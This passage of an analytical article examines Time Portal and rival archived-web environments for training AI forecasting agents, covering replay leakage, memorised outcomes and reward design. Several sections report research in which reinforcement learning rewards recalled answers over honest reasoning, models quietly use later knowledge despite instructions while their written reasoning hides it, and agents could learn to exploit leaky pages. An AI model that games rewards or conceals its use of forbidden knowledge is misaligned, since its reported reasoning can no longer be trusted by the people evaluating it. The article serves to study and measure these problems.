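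Real leaks are unlikely to be so regular. They tend to reveal some answers completely and others not at all, and a correlation detects that pattern well. If the replay revealed a random 4% of the answers and otherwise reproduced the live forecasts exactly, the signed errors would correlate at about √0.96, or 0.98. Epochal's result is therefore consistent with up to about 14 fully leaked answers among the 347. The true number is probably lower, because ordinary variation between runs must account for some of the gap between 0.98 and 1.

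Epochal could remove most of this doubt by publishing the average Brier score for the live run and the replay. It has plenty of questions for the purpose. If the squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 and correlate at 0.98, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

0.2 × √(2 × 0.02/347) ≈ 0.002.

A shift of 0.01 would stand out clearly. Comparing two different forecasters is much harder because their errors are less alike and cancel less. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* estimates that telling a good forecaster from a great one takes more than 1,000 hard questions.

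The live run and the replay also share the same outcomes, and this alone can make their errors look alike. Take two forecasters who pick probabilities at random, without regard to each other or to the events. Their forecasts have a variance of 0.04, and half of the events happen, so the outcome has a variance of 0.25. Each signed error is the forecast minus the outcome and has a variance of 0.29. The errors have only the outcome in common, so their correlation is

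0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86.

Neither forecaster knows anything, and they don't agree with each other, yet the figure looks impressive.

Absolute errors avoid this problem when half of the events happen and the forecasts are centred on 0.5, but not when most events don't happen, which is common on markets that list many candidates for one prize. Suppose 20% of the events happen and both forecasters pick numbers around 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their absolute errors average 0.8 when an event happens and 0.2 when it doesn't, and the two forecasters' errors correlate at 0.85.

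Epochal's own test includes a rough control, which gives better evidence for Time Portal than the 0.98 alone. The no-web agents answered the same questions, with the same outcomes, but their errors correlated with the live agents' errors at only 0.49. Unless the no-web agents guessed far more wildly than the live ones, shared outcomes and general knowledge can't explain most of the match, and the agents using Time Portal must have found much the same information as they had found live.

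Even two live runs would not match perfectly, because language models choose their words partly at random. The same agent might search for different phrases on two attempts at one question and answer 0.62 the first time and 0.70 the second. To measure this variation, Epochal would need a second live run made at the same time as the first. If the two live runs also correlated at 0.98, the replay would be indistinguishable from a live run by this measure, whereas a correlation of 0.995 would mean the archive was losing a little information.

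A live-to-live correlation of only 0.90 would call for an explanation, because a replay shouldn't resemble a live run more than another live run does. One innocent explanation would be averaging. If single attempts correlate at 0.90, averages of five attempts correlate at

(5 × 0.90)/(1 + 4 × 0.90) = 0.98.

量子位 describes one live baseline and three repeats, without a second live run, and doesn't mention how many attempts stand behind each forecast.

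Even at a correlation of 0.98, individual forecasts can differ noticeably. If the errors are signed and both runs have a Brier score of 0.15, the typical gap between the live and replayed forecasts for the same question is √(2 × 0.15 × 0.02), or about 0.08. An agent that forecast 0.60 live might well forecast 0.68 in the replay. That gap is small enough for practice, though someone studying one important forecast would want to repeat it several times.

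### A few weeks back

The replay went back only weeks, to a period when Epochal could save pages with its own crawler. The archive might have a copy of a busy news site's page from a minute before the live agent opened it. A replay of 2009 has to rely on copies that other people saved, perhaps once a month, and many pages will be missing. A high correlation for autumn 2026 is therefore a best-case result.

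Epochal can't run the same test for 2009, but it could delete copies from its recent archive until the pages from autumn 2026 were as sparse as those from 2009, then replay the 347 questions again. If the correlation fell to 0.80, developers would have a reasonable estimate of what they lose by training on old dates. They could then decide whether to keep using 2009 or ask more questions about recent months instead.

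Even for recent dates, the result may also apply less well to customers' replays if Epochal saved pages as its agents opened them during the live run and added those copies to the archive. The replay would then have had exactly the evidence it needed, which an ordinary customer's replay wouldn't have. The launch coverage doesn't mention whether Epochal did this. A fair test would use only copies that the crawler had saved without help from the agents.

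One strength of the test is that Kalshi and Polymarket wrote Epochal's questions before the events happened. The wording of a question written afterwards can reveal the answer even if no web page does. For example, nobody in 2019 was likely to ask whether all the schools in Italy would close the following March, so the question hints that something extraordinary happened. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) reduces this risk by using fixed rules to write new questions about the past. One such question, set on 1 July 2026, is whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter will exceed 0.6%. That threshold is the first estimate for the first quarter, so it doesn't depend on the second-quarter result.

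The test measured how faithful the replay was, not how well the agents forecast. 量子位 points out that the agents repeated even their old mistakes in Time Portal. An agent that was badly wrong on the live web and just as wrong in the replay would raise the correlation. This is desirable in a practice environment, because a replay that corrected an agent's mistakes would leave it with nothing to learn.

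### Filtering today's web

Other developers have tried to replay the past without a thirty-year archive. The simplest method is to limit an ordinary search engine to results dated before the question. *ForecastGym* compared this method with search results saved at the time, using 60 questions that had since resolved. Even with the date filter, 17% to 27% of the results from three commercial search services leaked later information. Results from the best service revealed the outcome of 43% of the questions, and results from the worst revealed the outcome of 92%.

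The scores improved accordingly. Forecasts based on the saved results had a Brier score of 0.224, while those based on filtered searches scored between 0.080 and 0.194, depending on the search service. The difference between 0.224 and 0.194 was too small to rule out chance. Anyone who trusted the filter would mistake a score of 0.080 for outstanding forecasting skill.

A date filter fails because one page can contain text from many dates. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* gives the example of Yahoo Finance's page of past prices for Apple shares. The page's address is years old, and a search engine may give it an old date, but its table includes prices up to the present. A model asked to predict last month's highest price can therefore find the answer in the table.

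Agentic Time Machine therefore uses a language model to read each search result and page before the forecasting agent does. The model receives the question, the simulated date and the correct answer. It removes anything that states or strongly implies the answer or shows signs of a later date. For a football question set on 17 January 2026, it removed a search result headed "Coventry 2-1 Leicester" and an interview from two days after the match.

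Its developers tested agents built on five models, with and without the filter, on 61 past questions from FutureX, the live forecasting benchmark. The agents scored between 48 and 69 out of 100 without the filter and between 23 and 35 with it. So the filter blocks many answers, but the drop alone doesn't show whether it misses some or also blocks other information.

The unfiltered agents did worse than Epochal's agents, whose errors were almost zero when they searched today's web. Some pages the unfiltered agents needed had disappeared or moved behind paywalls, and the agents sometimes searched badly or misread what they found. The answers were also harder to look up than those to yes-or-no market questions. Eighteen of the 61 questions asked for a number or an open-ended answer, and these carried 40% of the weight in the score.

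Because the filter is given the answer, it may also remove correct predictions made before the event. Suppose five columnists wrote about an election the week before, and four correctly predicted that the mayor would win. The filter may remove those four columns because they imply her victory, and leave the one that was wrong. Wang and colleagues cite a real case in which the filter withheld a forecast of an award nomination, published two days before the announcement. In a test, such removals make an agent look worse than it is. In training, the agent might learn that a candidate with unusually little support in the press is likely to have won.

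Agentic Time Machine also lets through pages whose date it can't determine. Wang and colleagues mention an undated post that misled an agent with a price from the wrong day.

Time Portal also compared replays with live forecasts, but differently from Epochal. It plotted the score of each of 11 replay runs against the same method's score on live FutureX questions in one week of May 2026, and the correlation was 0.92. This tests whether methods that do well in replays also do well live, but not whether an agent gives the same answer to the same question in both, so the 0.92 can't be compared directly with Epochal's 0.98.

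The 0.92 correlation is also much less certain. If the 11 runs were independent, its 95% interval would be about 0.71 to 0.98. But they came from only five methods, three of which supplied three runs each, and all the runs of one method share a single live score. Counting each method as one point widens the interval to 0.20 to 0.99. Establishing that replays rank forecasters correctly would take a comparison of dozens of methods.

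Wang and colleagues built FABench, a system that takes half of the results for each search from an archive of pages saved before the simulated date. For questions set on 1 July 2026, this archive held about 20.1 million news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles in their last version before that day. The other half can come from today's web, but a language model first judges whether the text was public before the simulated date. The model is given neither the question nor the answer, and it withholds any page whose timing is unclear.

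In the runs that relied entirely on screened web search, the screener withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. To check its decisions, Wang and colleagues had it review 3,087 pages twice, once quickly and once with more reasoning. The two reviews agreed on 95.7% of the pages. In 14 cases, the quick review passed a page that the careful review found to contain later information.

Fourteen of the 3,087 pages leaked, or just under half a percent. If an agent opened 40 pages for one question and each had that chance of leaking, it would see at least one leak about 17% of the time. Most leaks wouldn't concern the question at hand, so they probably affect test results only slightly. The risk is greater in reinforcement learning, because an agent that makes millions of attempts has many chances to discover which kinds of page leak.

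### Saving the pages in advance

The alternative is to save pages before anybody knows the outcome. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, did this for Bench to the Future, which Wildman and colleagues introduced in June 2025. They attached tens of thousands of saved web pages to each question so that an agent could research it later without the live web. They reported results comparable to those from live forecasting. The third edition has 1,907 questions.

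FutureSearch collects the pages for a question while the question is still open. A page saved then can't contain the outcome, even if its publisher later edits the original. But the developer has to choose the questions before saving the pages, so it's too late to use this method to test an agent on events from 2009. Wang and colleagues note about the second edition that models trained later need new questions with newly saved pages.

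Agents search these collections with an engine called RetroSearch, which sends each query to Google's live search and drops every result that isn't in the saved collection. The remaining pages are old, but Google ranks them as it would today. This can reveal later information by favouring whatever became prominent afterwards, a problem FutureSearch acknowledges. The ranking can also change between runs, which makes it hard to tell whether a new version of an agent is better or just got better search results.

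*FutureSim* (2026) uses its own collection of news articles instead of Google. The collection holds 7.36 million articles from 141 sources, published between January 2023 and March 2026. The simulation covers 88 days and adds each day's articles in turn, about 244,000 in total. The agent therefore has to revise its forecasts as news arrives, which is closer to an analyst's work than answering a question once. It can use a command line and read and write files, but it can't download anything or open article folders dated after the current simulated day. News articles leave out much of what a forecaster might want, such as company filings, opinion polls and old versions of official websites.

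Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, entered the same market on 26 November 2026, two days after Epochal's launch. Its product, also called Time Machine, searches snapshots of the web that are up to 365 days old. That is much less than three decades, but most questions about the past year fall after a model's training cutoff, so a developer who only wants trustworthy tests might not need anything older. If the 365-day window moves forward with the calendar, though, the developer couldn't repeat a test thirteen months later.

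| System | How it excludes later pages | Period covered | Published check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time Portal | Returns copies saved by the simulated time | 1996 to 2026 | Errors on 347 questions correlate with live errors at 0.98 |
| Bench to the Future | Saves pages while each question is open | Dates of its own questions | Results comparable to live forecasting |
| Agentic Time Machine | A model that knows the answer filters today's web | Any past date, in principle | Scores of 11 runs correlate with live scores at 0.92 |
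| FABench | Combines saved pages with web pages screened by a model that doesn't know the answer | Dates its news archive covers | Second review of 3,087 screened pages |
| FutureSim | Shows only news articles from before the simulated day | January 2023 to March 2026 | None known |
| Perplexity's Time Machine | Searches stored snapshots | Past 365 days | None known |

### Was Time Portal first?

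Seventeen months before Epochal's launch, Bench to the Future already let agents research past questions without access to later pages, so 雷峰网 is too generous in calling Time Portal the first true point-in-time environment for agents. FutureSim added a command line and a simulated calendar in May 2026, half a year before the launch. The basic idea goes back at least to Autocast, a 2022 benchmark that paired past forecasting questions with documents published before the forecast date, though, as Wang and colleagues point out, it confined forecasters to a collection made in advance.

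The claim could hold if "true" means that the environment covers everything an agent touches. Of the six systems, only Time Portal is known to combine general web pages from three decades with a computer whose clock, software and downloads match the date. FutureSim's agents have a working computer but no web access. FABench's agents can reach the wider web, but some of what they read is present-day text that a language model has judged to be safe. Epochal can fairly claim to have built the most complete simulation, covering the longest period, in 90 days.

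Its check against live forecasting is also the most direct in the table, because it compares answers to the same questions one by one. But Epochal ran the test on its own product, and repeating it will be expensive for outsiders. A free account allows 100 requests, so an agent that makes forty per forecast would run out on the third question, with 344 questions left.

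## What a model already remembers about the past

Epochal's test ruled out memory leakage by using questions that were still open, but a model may already know the outcomes of events from most of the thirty years in Time Portal's archive. A model trained on text up to 2026 has learned who won the American presidential election of 2008, even if its computer's clock is set to an earlier date. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls this "parametric leakage" because the information is in the model's parameters, or weights.

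雷峰网 reports that Time Portal still hasn't fully solved memory leakage. It says Epochal couldn't erase what a model remembers, so it started by sealing off the outside environment. The launch coverage doesn't describe a plan for dealing with the memory itself.

### What models can recall

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for economic figures, giving it only the name of each figure and a date. The version they used has a training cutoff of October 2023. Its answers for the closing level of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were off by an average of 0.6% for 8,488 trading days before the cutoff and by 17% for later days. Its answers for the monthly unemployment rate since 1990 were off by 0.03 percentage points.

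Ordinary news text can also reveal its date to a model. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the front-page headlines from single issues of the *Wall Street Journal* and asked when each issue came out. For issues from before its cutoff, GPT-4o named the right year 98% of the time and the exact day 47% of the time.

The model remembered some companies less reliably. Without earlier prices to work from, its month-end prices for Apple shares since 1990 moved in the right direction only 73% of the time. That rose to 84% when the researchers supplied the two previous month-end prices, compared with about half for the few months after the cutoff. A little information from the period can help a model recall what came next. An agent in Time Portal may read dozens of pages from the simulated date, and any of them could have the same effect.

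Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, asked Meta's Llama 3.3 whether a company's share price had risen or fallen on a given day, and allowed it to answer "unknown". One of the days was 29 July 2020, when Kodak shares more than quadrupled during trading after the company announced a government loan to make drug ingredients. Given only the company's name and the date, the model assigned "up" a probability of 0.9999. Across all companies, the average probability it assigned to "up" and "down" together fell almost to zero in the year after its training cutoff.

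A model can also appear to remember an outcome it has never read about. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, asked models whether the American economy had grown faster than 2% a year in each quarter from 2000 to 2024. They measured how often a model gave a fast quarter a higher probability than a slow one; random guessing would give 50%. A small model trained only on text from before 2012 did so 64% of the time overall and 60% for quarters after 2011. Its general leanings about dates and eras happened to match the economy's record.

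A fair test therefore compares ordinary models with models whose training data can't have included the answer. A set of such models scored 48%, and six of the seven ordinary models in the study did significantly better. The ordinary models had between 1.5 and 14 billion weights and seemed to remember which years were good or bad, but the data couldn't show whether they remembered individual quarters. GPT-4o, which is probably far larger, gave quarterly growth to within 0.15 percentage points on average. A developer who wants the strongest forecaster will usually start from a large model, which is likely to remember more.

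### What training rewards

Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning on the Lehman question and the model makes sixteen attempts. In four, it recalls the bankruptcy and answers 0.97 (a Brier score of 0.0009). In the other twelve, it weighs the evidence and answers 0.1 (a score of 0.81). The average score is about 0.61. The four recalled answers are better than average by 0.61 and the twelve reasoned ones are worse by 0.20, so training makes the model more likely to recall the outcome and less likely to reason carefully.

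An attempt that somehow reached 0.97 by reasoning would earn the same reward as one that remembered the outcome. If all sixteen attempts recalled the bankruptcy, they would score about the same, leaving almost nothing to reinforce, so the question would waste computing time but do little harm. The harm comes from questions whose answers the model remembers on only some attempts.

A vague memory is enough to distort the score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe a leaked forecast as a mixture,

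forecast = (1 − *w*) × honest forecast + *w* × outcome,

where *w* is 0 for no memory and 1 for perfect recall. The remaining error is 1 − *w* times the honest one, so the Brier score is (1 − *w*)² times the honest score. With *w* at 0.5, the model avoids 75% of the penalty. Even at 0.3 it avoids 51%.

Half remembering Lehman's collapse would move a model's forecast from 0.1 to 0.55 and cut the penalty from 0.81 to 0.20. For an event that happened and that the model would have forecast at 0.9 without any memory of it, half remembering the outcome would cut the penalty by less than 0.01. Training therefore rewards memory most on surprising events, which are also the events customers would most like to have predicted.

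Zhang and Stadie tested how remembering outcomes affects forecasts by training two copies of a 35-billion-weight Qwen model. Both copies saw the same text, including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. With one document per question, that copy's Brier score improved by about 0.01 relative to the other's. With sixteen, it improved by about 0.04, and with sixty-four, by 0.063. The copies did equally well on questions with no documents.

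With sixty-four documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest. The formula predicted a larger gain on the hardest fifth, so memory seems to have less influence when it contradicts everything else the model has learned. These document counts don't translate directly to a model's original training, where sixty-four documents would be scattered among trillions of words, though a famous bankruptcy produces many thousands of documents.

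Training on forecasting questions can also teach a model about past events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that trains on a question about who will win an election and then on one about who will win the primaries. The reward for the first question gives it a strong hint about the second. Putting the questions in date order avoids this, but then each question comes just after the events the model last learned about, so it practises only short-range forecasting.

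### How much memory improves real scores

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie showed that this is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least thirty days after each model's cutoff, so none could have read the answers in training. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions than on the later half, because their background knowledge was fresher for events just after the cutoff. This is a legitimate advantage, but it produces the same pattern of scores as leakage.

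They therefore looked for a sudden drop in performance at the cutoff, because a model's knowledge should go stale gradually, while its memory of outcomes should stop there. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has a documented cutoff of December 2025. Its advantage over the human crowd fell by 0.078 in Brier score at the cutoff, relative to forecasts that related models had made in real time, but only 60 questions fell before it. Compared with other companies' models, the drop was only 0.034, which could have been chance. The other leading models showed no significant drop at their own cutoffs, though most of the tests would probably have missed an effect smaller than 0.05.

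Studies of economic forecasting also give mixed results on whether memory helps. Gao and colleagues had Llama 3.3 predict the next day's share returns from news headlines and found that its predictions were more accurate for the companies and days it seemed to remember. A typical increase in recall strengthened the link between forecast and return by about a third, but the effect disappeared after the model's training cutoff. Arunkumar and colleagues found no detectable benefit from memory when they used models' readings of Federal Reserve documents as one input to a forecast of economic growth. Their test could reliably detect only differences in forecast error of about 9% or more, so it couldn't confirm differences of a few per cent.

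The model clearly remembers some of the past, but how much this affects a score depends on the question and on how directly the model can use what it recalls. Epochal therefore can't apply one standard correction to every practice score. Correcting the average wouldn't help training either, because reinforcement learning rewards individual attempts.

### Telling a model to forget

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to ignore anything it knows from after a chosen date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) uses a prompt that tells the model its memory ends on that date and adds that, even if something feels familiar, "you must assume you never learned it".

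In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues tried a similar approach with nine models and 477 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. About 200 of the questions resolved before every model's training cutoff, and 276 resolved after every cutoff. The models did much better on the older questions. Telling them to use nothing from after 1 January 2023 closed 48% of that gap overall. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and world affairs, probably because elections and wars get far more coverage.

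The 52% may overstate the failure. A model that followed the instruction would forecast everything from January 2023, and events in 2025 are harder to predict from that date than events later in 2023. Human forecasters found the two groups of questions about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, but they forecast within two weeks of each question's opening, so they did not have to predict the 2025 events from as far back.

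Li and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two models on the same questions, which resolved in the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204 (lower is better). GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions too recent for either model to have read about, so general ability doesn't explain DeepSeek's advantage.

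Some failures were easy to spot. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 1.00 and explained that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the new member, which they did only in March of that year. Most failures were much harder to spot. Reasoning models, which reinforcement learning has trained to work through problems at length, had a larger remaining gap than the others (0.086 against 0.064 when they answered directly). Yet almost 99% of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events. Epochal therefore can't make practice safe just by discarding attempts that mention the future.

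Lopez-Lira and colleagues got an even clearer result when they told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether quarterly economic growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of quarters from then until its real training cutoff. After the real cutoff it was right only 40% of the time, but that figure comes from no more than six quarters.

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) test whether a model ignores later knowledge when told to, using a method that doesn't require knowing the actual outcome. They give the model some economic statistics, tell it to use no other knowledge from after 2002, and ask for a forecast as of May 2005. Then they repeat the request with the same statistics but a date well after the model's release. A model that follows the instruction should give the same range of forecasts both times, but none of the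 models they tested did.

In one example, the Chinese model Kimi K2 forecast an American interest rate of 5% for May 2006 and supported it with a plausible account of Federal Reserve policy in the 1990s. The forecast was correct, which could be luck, but the example shows how hard it is to tell reasoning from recall by reading a model's explanation. Failing the test also doesn't prove that a model remembers outcomes, since someone whose knowledge stopped in 2002 might reasonably be less confident about 2035 than about 2005.

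### Removing knowledge and disguising questions

Unlearning goes further than an instruction because it trains the model again to stop producing certain facts. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that the model's answers alone can't show whether it has forgotten the facts or only learned to hide them. Hidden facts are a particular risk for Epochal, because reinforcement learning would reward any attempt in which a hidden fact improved the forecast, and so might bring that fact back.

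The amount to remove is also a problem. Preparing a model to practice in 2008 would mean deleting eighteen years of knowledge, including the changes in tone and emphasis that followed the financial crisis. Nobody has a complete list of those changes, and deleting too much could damage the general knowledge that makes the model worth training.

Another approach is to disguise the question, so that Lehman becomes "Company A" and September 2008 becomes "month 9". Lopez-Lira and colleagues tried this with companies' earnings calls, replacing names, places, dates and numbers with labels. GPT-4o still identified every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. From one disguised call about delayed furniture orders, it correctly named the company (Ethan Allen), the quarter and the year.

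Disguises may work better for small companies, which models remember less well. But an agent in Time Portal chooses its own searches, and it can't look up a company whose name it doesn't know, so Epochal would have to translate each search and disguise every page returned, including the photographs and the web address. The disguise would also hide evidence that an honest forecaster could use, such as a company's reputation.

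### Counting the questions that remain

The safest remedy for an existing model is to use only questions that resolved after its training cutoff, but the stated cutoff needs some checking because it can be too early or too late. When Paleka and colleagues told GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023, that its cutoff was November, it gave the date of a mid-November meeting between President Biden and President Xi. It may have guessed, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit, but the researchers suggest leaving a few months' margin. Arunkumar and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, and found that its Federal Reserve documents stopped about a year before the official cutoff.

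Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, has a documented cutoff of January 2026. By early December 2026, ten full months have passed since then. Setting aside the first three as a margin leaves the seven months from May to November, about 2% of the archive's thirty years.

Paleka and colleagues found that 1,000 to 6,000 questions resolved each month on the prediction platform Manifold in the second half of 2024. More than half had fewer than twelve forecasters, and some were trivial, such as whether the person asking would lift weights that day. ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on several platforms, selects its questions more strictly. Zhang and Stadie took 1,646 resolved market questions from its archive, covering just over two years, or about 60 a month.

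| Questions counted | Per month | In seven months |
|---|---|---|
| All resolved on Manifold | 1,000 to 6,000 | 7,000 to 42,000 |
| Manifold, at least twelve forecasters | Under 500 to 3,000 | Under 3,500 to 21,000 |
| Zhang and Stadie's ForecastBench set | About 60 | About 430 |

These rates are only a rough guide to 2026. Kalshi and Polymarket now supply many more contracts, but a large share are about sport, including 468 of the 914 Polymarket questions in one ForecastBench count. Filtering by number of forecasters also removes some good questions that few people answered. Developers can add to the supply by writing their own questions about recent events.

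Even so, the shortage is severe. The developer also has to keep some questions for testing, and these should be later than the training questions. If it reserves the last two months, fewer than 15,000 questions remain for training in the middle row. Epochal might get 40 million attempts for $20 million. That would be over 2,600 attempts at each question, compared with sixteen if it had 2.5 million questions, and the model might just memorize the answers.

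The period is also too short for practicing long-range forecasting. An agent could start from a simulated date before the cutoff, but its model would already have been trained on much of what happened between that date and the outcome. If simulated dates must also fall after the cutoff, no question can run for more than seven months. Each month adds another month of questions, but a developer who switches to a model with a later cutoff loses some of the old ones.

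### Models that stop at a date

Training a new model only on text from before a chosen date keeps old questions usable. Researchers call such models *chronologically consistent*. ChronoGPT is a family of these models with about 1.55 billion weights each, and it has one version for each year from 1999 to 2024, the year in which that version's training text ends. Arunkumar and colleagues used the 2008 version to read a Federal Reserve statement from 2009. DatedGPT has twelve versions with 1.3 billion weights each, one for each year from 2013 to 2024.

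The versions of DatedGPT differ mainly in their training cutoff, so they also help measure memory. According to Arunkumar and colleagues, the developers found that versions predicted share returns better when their training data covered the outcome period than when it stopped earlier.

The main drawback of date-limited models is that they are small. The largest that Gao and colleagues mention has 4 billion weights and was trained on 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion. A small model can do well on narrow tasks. Arunkumar and colleagues report that ChronoGPT predicted share returns about as well as a much larger Llama model, judged by profit relative to risk. But an agent that has to plan searches, compare forty news stories and run calculations needs more general ability than this task requires.

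More money would help train models with recent cutoffs. At $3 per chip-hour, a training run the size of V3's would cost about $8.4 million. With one such model trained on text up to the end of 2015, Epochal could use questions from the following eleven years. The training text would predate the pandemic and the full-scale war in Ukraine, so for a question from 2024 the agent would first have to read about them in the archive.

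Training a separate model of this size for each of the thirty years would cost about $250 million, more than twice Zhang's reported investment. It would be cheaper to train one model in date order and save a copy at the end of each year, as was done for StoriesLM, an earlier family of models trained on newspapers going back to 1900. The whole series might then cost little more than one full run, plus the cost of turning each copy into a useful agent. That last step can introduce later knowledge, because the examples that teach a model to follow instructions usually come from the present.

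Spending more money can't fix the shortage of early text. Lawrence and Giles estimated that the indexable web had 320 million pages in 1998. If each had about 700 tokens, they would supply 224 billion tokens, about one sixty-sixth of V3's training text. No archive saved all of those pages, and many were copies. Books and newspapers would add a good deal, but a model trained on text up to 1998 would probably still be much weaker than one trained on text up to 2015.

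Epochal hasn't announced a date-limited model, but its archive of dated page copies could probably supply the text for one, and Zhang and Kroiss have run pretraining before. To keep out later edits, the company would have to select copies by the date they were saved. If Fetch mistakenly returns an edited page, Epochal can correct the archive and run the question again, but once a model has trained on that page, the only sure fix is to retrain the model.

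## Training a model on questions whose answers are known

Epochal has published no result showing that training in Time Portal improves a model's forecasts. But several other teams have trained forecasting models on resolved questions, and their experiments show roughly what such training can achieve and where it goes wrong. The two experiments closest to Epochal's plan, both from October 2026, used agents that did their own searching.

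### One training step

Suppose the question is whether a takeover will close by 30 June 2026, and the simulated date is 1 April. The agent makes four attempts. In each one, it searches, opens pages, may run a calculation, and then submits a probability. Because its model generates text partly at random, the agent searches and reasons differently each time, and its four answers are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8.

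The training program then looks up the outcome, gives each attempt a reward of 1 minus its Brier score, and compares that reward with the average reward of the four attempts.

| Forecast | Reward if the deal closes | Against the average | Reward if it collapses | Against the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.115 | 0.75 | +0.185 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.025 | 0.64 | +0.075 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | +0.045 | 0.51 | −0.055 |
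| 0.8 | 0.96 | +0.095 | 0.36 | −0.205 |

Finally, the program adjusts the model's weights so that everything the model wrote in an above-average attempt, including its search queries, becomes slightly more likely, and everything in a below-average attempt slightly less likely. Developers call this method *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). It is crude because a pointless search in a good attempt gets as much credit as the one that found the regulator's decision. Training therefore favours useful searches over pointless ones only across many questions.

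Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained an agent this way in *Do Your Own Research*. The agent made eight attempts at each of 64 questions per step, and went through about 2,100 questions once in 33 steps. An attempt that ended without a forecast scored 0.55, while a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.75, so the agent could always score higher by answering. It submitted a forecast 79% of the time before training and almost always afterwards.

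A forecast by this fairly small model costs about 1.1 cents, so its 16,896 practice attempts would cost less than $200, not counting the cost of adjusting the weights. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) puts the cost at about $1 per forecast with a leading model. The earlier guess of 50 cents for Epochal is between the two.

### Why an honest probability earns the most

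Training on a single outcome moves the model's forecast towards 1 if the takeover closes and towards 0 if it collapses. These effects balance at the honest forecast, which gets the best Brier score on average.

When the event happens, raising the forecast *q* a little reduces the penalty (1 − *q*)² at a rate of 2(1 − *q*). When it doesn't, the same change increases the penalty *q*² at a rate of 2*q*. If the true chance is *p*, the average upward pull is

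2*p*(1 − *q*) − 2(1 − *p*)*q* = 2(*p* − *q*).

This is positive when the forecast is too low, negative when it is too high, and zero only when *q* equals *p*. For example, if the forecast is 0.75 and the true chance is also 0.75, three quarters of the events happen and each pulls the forecast up with a strength of 0.5, while the other quarter each pull it down with a strength of 1.5. Averaged over all the events, the upward and downward pulls are both 0.375, so the forecast stays where it is.

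Many reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. The unsquared distance between forecast and outcome, for example, pulls the forecast up or down with the same strength whatever its value. For events with a 0.75 chance of happening, the forecast is pulled up three times for every time it is pulled down, on average, so the model learns to answer 1.

The *logarithmic score* does reward honesty. It charges −ln(*q*) if the event happens and −ln(1 − *q*) if it doesn't, and its average upward pull is

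(*p* − *q*)/(*q*(1 − *q*)).

This is also zero only at *q* = *p*, but the division makes the pull much stronger near 0 and 1. Suppose a forecaster says 0.01 about events with a true chance of 0.05, and 0.45 about events with a true chance of 0.49. The Brier score adds an average penalty of 0.0016 in both cases. The logarithmic score adds 0.041 for the rare events, about 13 times the 0.003 it adds for the others. An insurer would prefer the logarithmic score, since underestimating a rare disaster fivefold is a much worse mistake than saying 45% instead of 49%.

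The drawback of the logarithmic score is that a forecast of 0 for something that then happens earns an infinite penalty. When Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this score in *AlphaBet*, they set a minimum probability to prevent this, but honest forecasts were then no longer exactly guaranteed to have the best expected score. For their main experiments they used the Brier score, which has a limited maximum penalty.

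Even with a good score, the training method can distort the forecasts. Standard GRPO also divides each attempt's advantage over the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the forecasts in a group lie close to *q*, the spread of their rewards is proportional to 1 − *q* when the event happens and to *q* when it doesn't. Dividing by that spread cancels the difference between the upward and downward pulls, so the Brier score starts to behave like the plain distance. According to a formula that Ye and colleagues derive, training pulls a model from a correct forecast of 0.75 towards 0.90, and from 0.90 towards 0.96.

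Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. With the division, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without it. One question was whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at an appearance with the French president. The overconfident model wrote that the probability was "extremely low, almost zero" and then answered exactly 0. Removing the division made the model sometimes mix Chinese into its English or write gibberish, so the researchers had to add penalties for nonsense.

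Ye and colleagues compared training with and without the division. The division worsened both the Brier and the logarithmic score but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely came true, so a developer who tracked only that percentage would have missed the damage.

### How much luck is in each score

Telling a forecast of 0.7 from one of 0.6 took about 340 questions, and detecting smaller improvements takes many more. If the true chance is 0.75 and training moves a model's forecast from 0.70 to 0.75, the Brier score falls by only 0.0025 on average. The new forecast scores 0.0275 better if the event happens and 0.0725 worse if it doesn't. The standard deviation of this difference is 0.043, so the average difference reaches twice its standard error only at about 1,200 independent questions.

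More generally, it takes about 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² questions to detect that an error of size *d* has been removed. An error of 0.20 takes 75 questions and an error of 0.025 takes 4,800, so later progress is much slower to confirm than early progress.

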